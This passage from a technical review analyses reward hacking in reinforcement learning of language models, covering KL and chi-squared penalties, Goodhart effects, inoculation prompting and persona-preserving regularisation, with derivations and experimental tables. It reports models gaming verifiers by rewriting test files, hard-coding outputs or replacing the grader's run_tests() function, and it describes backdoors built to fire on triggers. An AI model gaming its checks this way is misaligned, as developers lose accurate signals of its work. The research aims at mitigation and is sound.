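| Policy | Correct | Hack | Rejected | Odds of hack to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.790 | 1 to 20 |
| β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.581 | 1 to 20 |
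| β = 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.032 | 0.337 | 1 to 20 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 1 to 20 |

The hack rate rises almost fivefold from the top row to the bottom, but only because the policy gives fewer rejected answers. Hacks make up 1/21 of the accepted answers in every row.

The result applies to each prompt separately, so the share of hacks pooled over prompts can rise even when the share on each prompt stays the same. Suppose that the verifier accepts 80% of the answers to an easy prompt, all of them correct, and 10% of the answers to a hard prompt, half of them hacks. Pooled over both prompts, hacks make up 5.6% of accepted answers (0.05/0.90). If filtering raises acceptance to 100% on both, the pooled share rises to 25% because the hard prompt now contributes a larger share of the accepted answers. Li and colleagues calculate that filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057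 in their environment, so they compute the hacked share for each prompt and average the results. A study that reports only the pooled share could mistake this shift for amplification.

### Why real training departs from the filter

Actual training runs differ from this optimum because they take a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and because reinforcing one answer changes the probabilities of others.

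The odds can shift even in a very simple policy. Moya and colleagues consider a single prompt with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and a separate parameter for each. Let p_G be the probability of the correct answer, p_H that of the hack, and p their sum. Under gradient ascent in very small steps, the logarithm of the odds p_H/p_G changes at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

When a hack and the correct answer earn the same reward, training increases the lead of whichever is already more probable, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more. A hack that starts out one-twentieth as probable as the correct answer therefore loses ground to it, while a hack that starts out more probable gains ground.

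### The condition for a growing hacked share

Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition that holds for any differentiable policy. They divide all pairs of prompts and answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). The acceptance probability is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted answers that are hacks, pooled over prompts, is q = p_H/p. For each group, s is the gradient of the group's log probability, the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. Training moves the parameters along g, the gradient of p. The condition follows in four steps.

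1. The hacked share rises exactly when the log-odds z = log(p_H/p_G) rise. The gradient of z is s_H − s_G, so z changes at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g.
2. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore g = p_G s_G + p_H s_H = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H].
3. The three probabilities add up to one, so any gain in acceptance is a loss for the rejected group, and g = −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the expression in step 2 by 1 − p and this one by p, then adding them, gives g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].
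4. The bracket equals (s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G). Putting this into step 1 gives the result:

rate of change of z = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call the second term of this sum hack bias. Hacks are among the rewarded answers, so they contribute to the update in proportion to their share q. Hack bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself.

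The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, compares the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones with the change that favours hacks over correct answers. Leakage is positive if the two changes point in similar directions. For example, learning to return complete, runnable files might raise the probability of a rewritten test file by a larger factor than that of a solved puzzle. Leakage is negative if learning to do the task raises the probability of correct answers by a larger factor than that of hacks. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and shrink the hacked share.

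In the policy with three answers, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it already exceeds one half. The models in *Countdown-Code* rarely hacked at first, so hack bias was probably small then unless the gradients for hacks and correct answers differed greatly. Positive leakage is therefore a plausible explanation for the initial rise in hacking, although nobody has measured leakage in that environment.

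A growing hacked share doesn't necessarily mean that the policy gets worse. If acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 20%, the probability of a correct answer still increases from 36% to 64%. If acceptance then reaches 90% and the hacked share 40%, it falls to 54%. In general, p_G = p(1 − q), so its rate of change is

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

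Correctness falls when the second part exceeds the first. Moya and colleagues prove that this happens at some moment in a run if and only if the run contains two points between which the verifier's reward rises and correctness falls.

These results assume exact gradients, infinitely small steps, no KL penalty and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. They also describe only the current policy, because the gradients change as it trains. In the team's simulations of small policies, the outcome depended on the initial hacked share. Starting from 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. Starting from 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and starting from 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

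They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that began wrong but ended right, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacking was unusually easy in this task because copying the hint works on every prompt and doesn't require using the rules.

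### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters how many prompts a hack works on. Their 64 prompts are multiplication problems with two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every answer at every step. On each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same designated wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, and kept the number of verifier errors fixed.

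The starting model had an average hacked share of 0.128. When each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced the share to 0.025 and raised accuracy from 0.441 to 0.974. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 0.160 on average, with an accuracy of 0.840. The 0.160 average is unreliable, because the ten runs ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56 and their median, 0.11, is below the starting value. The experiment shows that, at this step size, training suppresses a hack much less when every prompt accepts it, but doesn't establish that training amplifies it.

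The explanation lies in parameters that all prompts share. If the verifier accepts a fraction V of the policy's answers to a prompt, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has an advantage of −V. Suppose that the policy writes the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, that a fraction u of the prompts accept it, and that each prompt's update affects the others equally. The average push on this answer is then proportional to

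u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training makes an answer more likely if the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the current acceptance rate, V. When V is 0.5, a wrong answer that three quarters of the prompts accept becomes more likely, and one that only a quarter accept becomes less likely. Once training raises V above 0.75, the first answer also becomes less likely.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, so that an update on one prompt could not affect another. The number of prompts with the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. When all 64 prompts had that wrong answer, the copies' hacked share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy reached 0.959. This is strong evidence that sharing parameters causes the effect in this environment.

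The formula u − V is a much less reliable predictor. At individual prompts, it gave the right sign for the other prompts' influence only 53% of the time. A version that also accounted for where the policy wrote the wrong answer, and for how strongly the prompts' updates affected one another, was right 70% of the time. Other effects of shared parameters were about as large as the one the formula describes.

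Whether the hacked share rises or falls also depends on the learning rate. The table gives the average change in the share at four learning rates for Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiment.

| Learning rate | Each prompt accepts a different wrong answer | All prompts accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 (main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
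| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

In every row, the widely accepted answer does better than the others, but whether either kind of hack grows depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.003, the widely accepted hack grew in all ten runs. With GRPO on sampled answers, as in real training, the change in the hacked share ranged from a fall of 0.103 to a rise of 0.663.

A KL penalty moved the policy back towards the filter result. This was harmful when training would otherwise have suppressed the hacks. When each prompt had a different wrong answer, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the hacked share to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

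### Repairs that remove equally many errors

The number of errors a verifier makes is therefore a poor guide to the damage they will do. Li and colleagues showed this with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one specific to that prompt. One repair made the verifier reject the shared answer on every prompt, and another made it reject all the prompt-specific answers. Each repair removed 64 errors, and training started from the same model in both cases.

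At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 0.987 after removing the common answer and 0.909 after removing the specific ones, a difference of 8 points. At 0.003, the difference was 38 points (interval 22 to 55). Policies with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a difference of 6 points, so sharing parameters explains most of the gap at the larger learning rate but perhaps none of it at the smaller. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so the lower accuracy could not be detected from the reward.

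These experiments are very different from language-model training. The answers have only two digits, and the researchers planted the hacks during supervised training instead of letting the policy discover them. In a real model, a common hack would be a strategy that can take many forms, such as rewriting the test file, rather than one fixed string.

Li and colleagues suggest that their findings may explain the conflicting results for language models. Each falsely accepted program in MBPP passes only one particular task's tests, whereas editing the test file works on every puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. They present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. Some evidence doesn't fully fit it. False acceptances on MBPP mostly held steady during training, while the toy model's prompt-specific hacks declined sharply at the smaller learning rates. Llama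 3.1 8B also hardly ever hacked in *Countdown-Code*, even though the exploit works on every puzzle and the model had seen examples of it.

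## How far does staying close to the starting model help?

When a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the odds between them the same as in the starting model. But reward models and rubrics give graded scores, so a hack can outscore a correct answer, and then the strength of the penalty matters a lot.

The argument for the penalty is that a reward model learns from comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote, so it has evidence about answers of that kind and must extrapolate to others. The penalty discourages the policy from writing answers that the starting model seldom wrote. *Correlated Proxies* makes the claim about the starting model's answers precise. If a learned reward's mean squared error on those answers is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the two rewards have a correlation of at least 1 − ε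 on them. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. The guarantee doesn't extend to answers that the starting model rarely writes, because they hardly affect the average error.

### An example with graded scores

Suppose a starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.20, hacks with probability 0.01 and is otherwise wrong. The reward model scores these answers 2, 5 and 0. The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. At β = 1, the three products are 0.20 × e² = 1.48, 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 and 0.79, so correct answers and hacks each have a probability of about 39%.

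| Policy | Correct | Hack | Wrong | Average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% | 0.45 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 26.7% | 2.4% | 70.8% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| β = 2 | 37.4% | 8.4% | 54.3% | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| β = 1 | 39.4% | 39.6% | 21.1% | 2.77 | 1.44 |
| β = 0.5 | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.3% | 4.84 | 4.24 |

If only correct answers have value, true quality more than doubles as the penalty weakens, then collapses as it weakens further. Correct answers become more common as long as their score of 2 is above the policy's average. The average reaches 2 at β ≈ 1.26, where 42.6% of answers are correct and 23% are hacks. With a weaker penalty than this, correct answers score below average and hacks increasingly replace them.

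Training with the penalty multiplies the ratio of hacks to correct answers by exp(3/β), which is greater than one for every β. Even at β = 5, the policy hacks more than twice as often as the starting model. A moderate penalty still helps because wrong answers are so common at first that correct answers can replace many of them before hacks become dominant. But the proxy score rises all the way down the table, even after quality has peaked, so a developer needs some independent measure of quality to choose β well.

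### The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues measured such a curve in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation and a gold reward model as the true reward. They expressed the policy's distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, reinforcement learning followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

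where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If the formula holds far enough out, the gold score is back at zero when d is e times its value at the peak, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so the policy could move further from the starting model before its gold score fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

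The team then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, and a stronger penalty just made the run settle at a shorter distance. At a given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. Stopping an unpenalised run early would have given as good a gold score. The result comes from a single experimental setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

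They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimised. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence to reach the same proxy score. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little to the divergence.

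Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. If so, collecting new comparisons during training should help. Under their formula, dividing the same total distance into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. This gain is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same across stages.

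### A large proxy gain at almost no distance

A more fundamental objection to the penalty rests on the possibility of small, well-aimed changes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed. In that case, the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

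The construction makes huge errors slightly more common. Suppose that under the starting model an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. For a chosen t, a new policy raises this probability to 1/t but keeps the relative frequencies the same among answers with errors above t and among the rest. Errors above t now occur in a fraction 1/t of answers, so they contribute at least one point to the average score however large t is. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The last column gives the divergence when the same change is made to a light-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability exp(−t).

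| t | Answers with an error above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the average proxy score rises by 1.3 to 1.5 points in every row, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model in 999 answers out of 1,000, so its true reward is almost unchanged. Raising the probability to 100/t instead, with a correspondingly larger t, would add more than 100 points while keeping the divergence as small as one likes. With the light tail, the score rises by one point in every row, and the divergence approaches 1.

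The penalty works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(proxy/β), which is the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). Because of this independence, the policy favours good answers as strongly as if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the policy's true reward without limit.

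To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which indicates a light tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using that string in 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so more dangerous ones could exist.

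Light-tailed errors don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, because the features that inflate a score also make an answer worse. Gold scores can fall even when the error is unbiased. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for answers of middling quality, so selecting for extreme proxy scores mostly selects middling answers.

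### Rewards with an upper limit

Catastrophic Goodhart in this strict sense can't occur with a verifier that returns 0 or 1. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to the square root of half the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.01, the average can change by at most about 0.07. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the effect.

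Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary hacking, though. The scores in the three-answer example never exceed 5, but the policy at β = 0.5 still hacks 95% of the time. It has to move further from the starting model to do so. Pinsker's limit also becomes uninformative at a divergence of 2, where it allows any average between 0 and 1.

A policy that always gives an answer that the starting model gives with probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from that model, which grows slowly as p shrinks. In the LeetCode environment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. If it does so at this rate on a problem that it can't solve, and every attempt earns a reward of 1, then hacking every time gives a KL divergence of about 7, and the optimal policy hacks in more than half of its answers for any penalty coefficient β below about 0.14. A penalty strong enough to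 prevent this would also hold back correct solutions that are equally rare at the start.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* keeps the idea of staying close to the starting model but measures closeness differently. It defines hacking as a fall in true reward below that of a base policy, which in RLHF is the starting model. This definition applies only when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, a correlation that optimisation can break.

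In the three-answer example, the true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the others. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.84 under the starting model, so the proxy is good by this standard. Under the optimal policy at β = 0.5, the correlation is −0.91, because nearly all answers are either hacks that score 5 or correct answers that score 2.

The paper proves a lower limit on the true reward, using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence in place of KL. With π for the new policy and π_base for the base policy,

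χ² = average over π's answers of (π / π_base − 1)

If r is the correlation under the base policy, and each reward's gain over the base policy is measured in that reward's standard deviations there, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof takes three steps.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and its variance is 1 − r².
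2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most the square root of its variance times χ². The average of the remainder can therefore grow by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
3. The rest of the proxy gain must be r times the true gain. Dividing by r gives the result.

The limit can be quite tight. For the policy at β = 1 in the example, it guarantees that at least 38.6% of answers are correct, and the actual figure is 39.4%.

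The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). In the example, λ is about 0.50, and the optimal policy gives 81% correct answers, 19% hacks and no wrong answers. With a KL penalty of any strength, at most 42.6% of answers are correct. This is because the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of the score, whereas under a χ² penalty the multiplier grows linearly above a threshold. In the example, the χ² multipliers are about 4 for correct answers and 19 for hacks, while the KL multipliers at β = 1 are 2 and 40.

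A χ² penalty also deals with the heavy-tailed errors in Kwa and colleagues' construction if the proxy's variance is finite. As t rises from 10 to 1,000 in the table above, the KL divergence falls from 0.37 to 0.01, but the χ² divergence rises from about 10 to about 1,000.

In practice, r is hard to estimate. It requires true-reward labels for a sample of the base policy's answers, and hacks are rare in such a sample. In the example, a sample of 100 labelled answers would contain no hacks 37% of the time. A sample without hacks would show a perfect correlation, so the formula would set the penalty to zero.

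### The RLHF result

*Correlated Proxies* tested both penalties on a chatbot policy with 1.4 billion parameters. It used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
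| Base policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse, which accounts for almost all of the benefit. The χ² penalty's advantage of 0.13 over the KL penalty is only half the standard deviation of the KL runs, although the χ² results varied less from run to run. Choosing the best coefficient for either penalty required the true reward, which an ordinary developer doesn't have. The true reward was a learned model, and the researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

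The paper also proposes comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, this is the same as comparing the probabilities of answers. The two comparisons differ when actions have lasting effects. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on individual actions did not improve on the base policy there, while a χ² penalty on occupancy measures cut the loss in true reward by about a third. Language models that act over many steps may have the same problem, but the paper includes no experiments on them.

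A penalty can also apply to only some outputs. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalised only the roughly 10% of generated images that the proxy ranked much higher than two other reward models did. Combined with resets of the reference model and a bonus for diversity, this gave a score of 0.92 for rendering text in images, against 0.93 with no penalty and 0.86 with a penalty on every image. It also avoided most of the loss of image quality seen without a penalty.

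### Why some RLVR recipes dropped the penalty

Several recent recipes for training with verifiers omit the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, removes it to let the policy change more freely, and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. It cites GLM-4.5 as an earlier model whose developers did the same. *MiMo* (2025), the report on Xiaomi's reasoning model, describes removing the penalty as a way to realise the policy's full potential without making training less stable.

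Two experiments described in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) support this reasoning. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty was unnecessary in large-scale training and limited the growth of answer length. When the Skywork-OR1 team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference model soon fell towards zero, and the model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Reasoning models often need long solutions that the starting model rarely writes, and a penalty on distance discourages such solutions.

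Other developers keep the penalty, mostly for stability. According to the same survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL made substantial gains with it in place, so it doesn't always prevent learning. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps it to limit drift when training data are scarce. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, gives a reason closer to reward hacking. Without the penalty, the model's language could deteriorate, its format could drift, and it could produce "exploitative outputs".

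*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed on tasks with sparse rewards when the researchers removed its KL term. That term measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the current batch of answers, not from the starting model, so the result doesn't show that staying close to the starting model helps. The term limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. Gao and colleagues' training algorithm had a similar built-in limit, which appeared to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit KL penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

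*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) anchors the policy differently, by adding a supervised loss that trains it to imitate its own correct answers. Its developers believe this reduces reward hacking. However, if a verifier decides which answers are correct, the loss could also reinforce hacks, because the policy would imitate any that the verifier accepts.

The original argument for the penalty is also weaker in RLVR. Nobody fits a test suite to the starting model's answers, so the tests can be just as accurate on programs that look very different from those answers. With a yes/no reward, the penalty doesn't lower the hacked share, and in Li and colleagues' toy model it preserved hacks that training would otherwise have removed.

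Dropping the penalty is still risky when the verifier has a flaw that the policy can exploit widely. The *Olmo 3* report found no over-optimisation, but this covers only problems that its evaluations could detect. Helff and colleagues later found 13 shortcuts in Olmo 3.1's answers, though a penalty might not have prevented them. The risk is greater when training combines verifiers with reward models, as in DeepSeek-R1's last stage.

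## Does it help to apply the penalty outside the graded answers?

The ordinary KL penalty applies to the same answers that earn the reward, so it resists useful changes to those answers as well as harmful ones. Some recent methods leave the graded answers free to change and penalize departures from the model's old behaviour elsewhere. One applies the penalty to the text of the prompt, and another to answers the model gives under a different system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request).

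In theory, such a penalty may not prevent any hacking. If a policy could set every probability separately, it could keep its old behaviour wherever the penalty applies and still hack on every graded answer, without being penalised. But a real network uses the same parameters everywhere, so a change in its graded answers usually alters its behaviour elsewhere too. The penalty works only if learning to hack disturbs the protected behaviour more than learning the task does. Nothing guarantees this, so the evidence for such penalties has to come from experiments.

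### Predictions over the prompt

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, including those in the prompt. The predictions on the prompt have no direct use during training, because the prompt's tokens are already known. But the model computes them from internal activations that it also uses to write the answer. If training changes how the model represents the task, for example from "solve this problem" to "get past this checker", its predictions on the prompt may change too.

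*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, turns this idea into a method called prompt KL regularisation. At each position in the prompt, the method measures the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions and adds the result to the training loss. The penalty doesn't apply to the answer's tokens, so the policy can write long solutions that the starting model would rarely have produced. The method doesn't require changing the reward or knowing what the hack looks like.

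The paper tested the new penalty on three reward-hacking tasks of different sizes. Standard training led to hack rates of up to 100%, while runs with the penalty stayed under 3%. The 100% figure is the worst case among the tasks, so the reduction may have been smaller on the others. Accuracy, measured against the true answers, was at least as good as with standard training. If these results hold up, the method prevents hacking without giving up what the model should learn.

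Two further experiments examined why the penalty works. The first used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Steering at the prompt's positions gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering at the answer's positions. The second experiment copied activations at the prompt's positions from one model into another, which could transfer hacking to the receiving model or reduce it. A model's tendency to hack is therefore partly determined before it writes the first token of its answer.

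This supports the paper's explanation but doesn't establish it. All the information a model has about a task when it starts its answer comes from processing the prompt, so changing the prompt's activations would probably affect most behaviours, including honest problem-solving. The penalty also constrains these activations only indirectly, because two networks can make identical predictions about the prompt and still pass different information to the answer. In a longer training run, the model might learn to hack without changing those predictions.

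### Asking for the hack during training

Another way to protect a model's normal behaviour is to make hacking depend on an instruction that users will never give. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and remove it when they use the trained model. They reason that a model trained on hacks without such a request learns to hack when answering ordinary questions. If the prompt asks for a hack, the same answer follows instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its ordinary behaviour.

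Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on Python problems for which every answer passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected output. The inoculated prompts asked for this, for example by requesting a program that passes the visible test but breaks on anything else. When tested without the instruction, these models hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tried, the model did better than before training, although every training answer was a hack. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid the language C#, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from using different prompts in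 training and testing.

In an experiment on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. A developer can use this to choose an instruction, but only after identifying the hack. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

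Inoculation limits where a behaviour appears but doesn't stop the model from learning it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Models inoculated with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant behaved normally by default. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and prompts about writing either insecure or secure code did so to some degree.

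Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the policy generates its own training answers. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation in their number game by adding to the training prompts a sentence that pointed towards the loophole. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the sentence was removed. But the training probably taught the models little about the game, because when nearly every rewarded answer is a hack, there are few correct solutions to reinforce.

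Wichers and colleagues suggest a different reinforcement learning procedure that might reduce this problem. The policy would answer ordinary prompts, and the inoculating instruction would appear only when the optimiser updates the model on those answers. The only hacks in the training data would then be those the policy finds without being asked.

### Holding the default persona in place

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why some behaviours learned under one system prompt spread to other prompts while others do not. They propose that a model has a default persona, roughly the character it shows without any system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. The effects of training should therefore spread widely if it changes this default persona, but stay local if it changes only a persona specific to one prompt.

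They tested this with 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours (among them reward hacking and a habit of mentioning goblins) and 15 training prompts. They defined narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A narrowness near zero means that the behaviour was about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt. For Qwen3-4B, narrowness correlated at 0.72 with how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. In another experiment, they first trained the model to answer under a given prompt as it would by default. This brought its persona under that prompt closer to its default persona, and hacking learned afterwards under the prompt spread much further. For one prompt, which described a competitive character, narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

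If changes to the default persona cause a behaviour to spread, protecting that persona should keep the behaviour from spreading. The team's method, persona-preserving regularisation, trains the model under one system prompt and penalises divergence from the starting model under another, usually the default of no system prompt.

In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty reduced hacking under other prompts but not under the training prompt. The team trained Qwen3-4B to hard-code test answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it hacked about 69% of the time under both this prompt and the others. With the penalty, the rate averaged 10.7% under other prompts but rose slightly to 74.2% under the training prompt. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with penalized rates of 24.5% under other prompts and 86.7% under the training prompt.

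The team also used the method to build backdoors, in which a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains a trigger such as a code or a date. The penalty cut misbehaviour from 28–49% to less than 5% when the trigger was absent, but left it at about 60% or more when the trigger was present. If such a penalty confines reward hacking to certain prompts without preventing it, a developer who tests the model only under its default prompt will see little wrong.

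### The loss for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, each step of the method has three parts.

1. The policy answers coding problems under the training prompt, the grader scores these answers, and GRPO computes its usual update.
2. The policy also answers problems with no system prompt. These answers earn no reward.
3. At each token of the ungraded answers, the method compares the policy's next-token probabilities with those of the frozen starting model. It multiplies the average KL divergence by a weight w and adds the result to the loss.

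With s_train for the training prompt, s_default for the default and π_ref for the starting model, the loss is

L = L_RL(s_train) + w · E[KL(π(· | s_default, x, y) ‖ π_ref(· | s_default, x, y))]

Here x is a problem, y is the part of the policy's own ungraded answer written so far, and the average runs over both.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the two distributions were reversed, so the penalty was averaged over what the starting model would have written. Averaging over the policy's answers instead gives a larger penalty to a hack that the policy has recently discovered. For example, if the starting model hacks in one answer in 1,000 and the policy hacks in half of its answers, the divergence in whether an answer is a hack is about 2.8 when averaged over the policy's answers but only 0.7 when averaged over the starting model's.

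### The test on one coding loophole

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment, where a program can replace the grader's run_tests() function with its own. A program earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or its replacement function, and another half point for compiling. Training lasted 200 steps, under a system prompt that describes an expert Python programmer and asks for correct code. The ordinary KL penalty and the new one both had a weight of 0.05. The inoculated model trained under a system prompt that explained the loophole and stated that exploiting it would count as perfectly correct.

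The table gives results on 150 new problems as percentages, with standard deviations over three runs. Every trained model except the inoculated one was trained with the programmer prompt.

| Training | Hack rate, programmer prompt | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hack rate, no system prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 49.8 ± 7.8 | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 41.8 ± 6.2 | 43.3 ± 2.4 |
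| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 42.0 ± 2.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7 ± 10.4 | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 23.3 ± 17.4 | 40.0 ± 0.7 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

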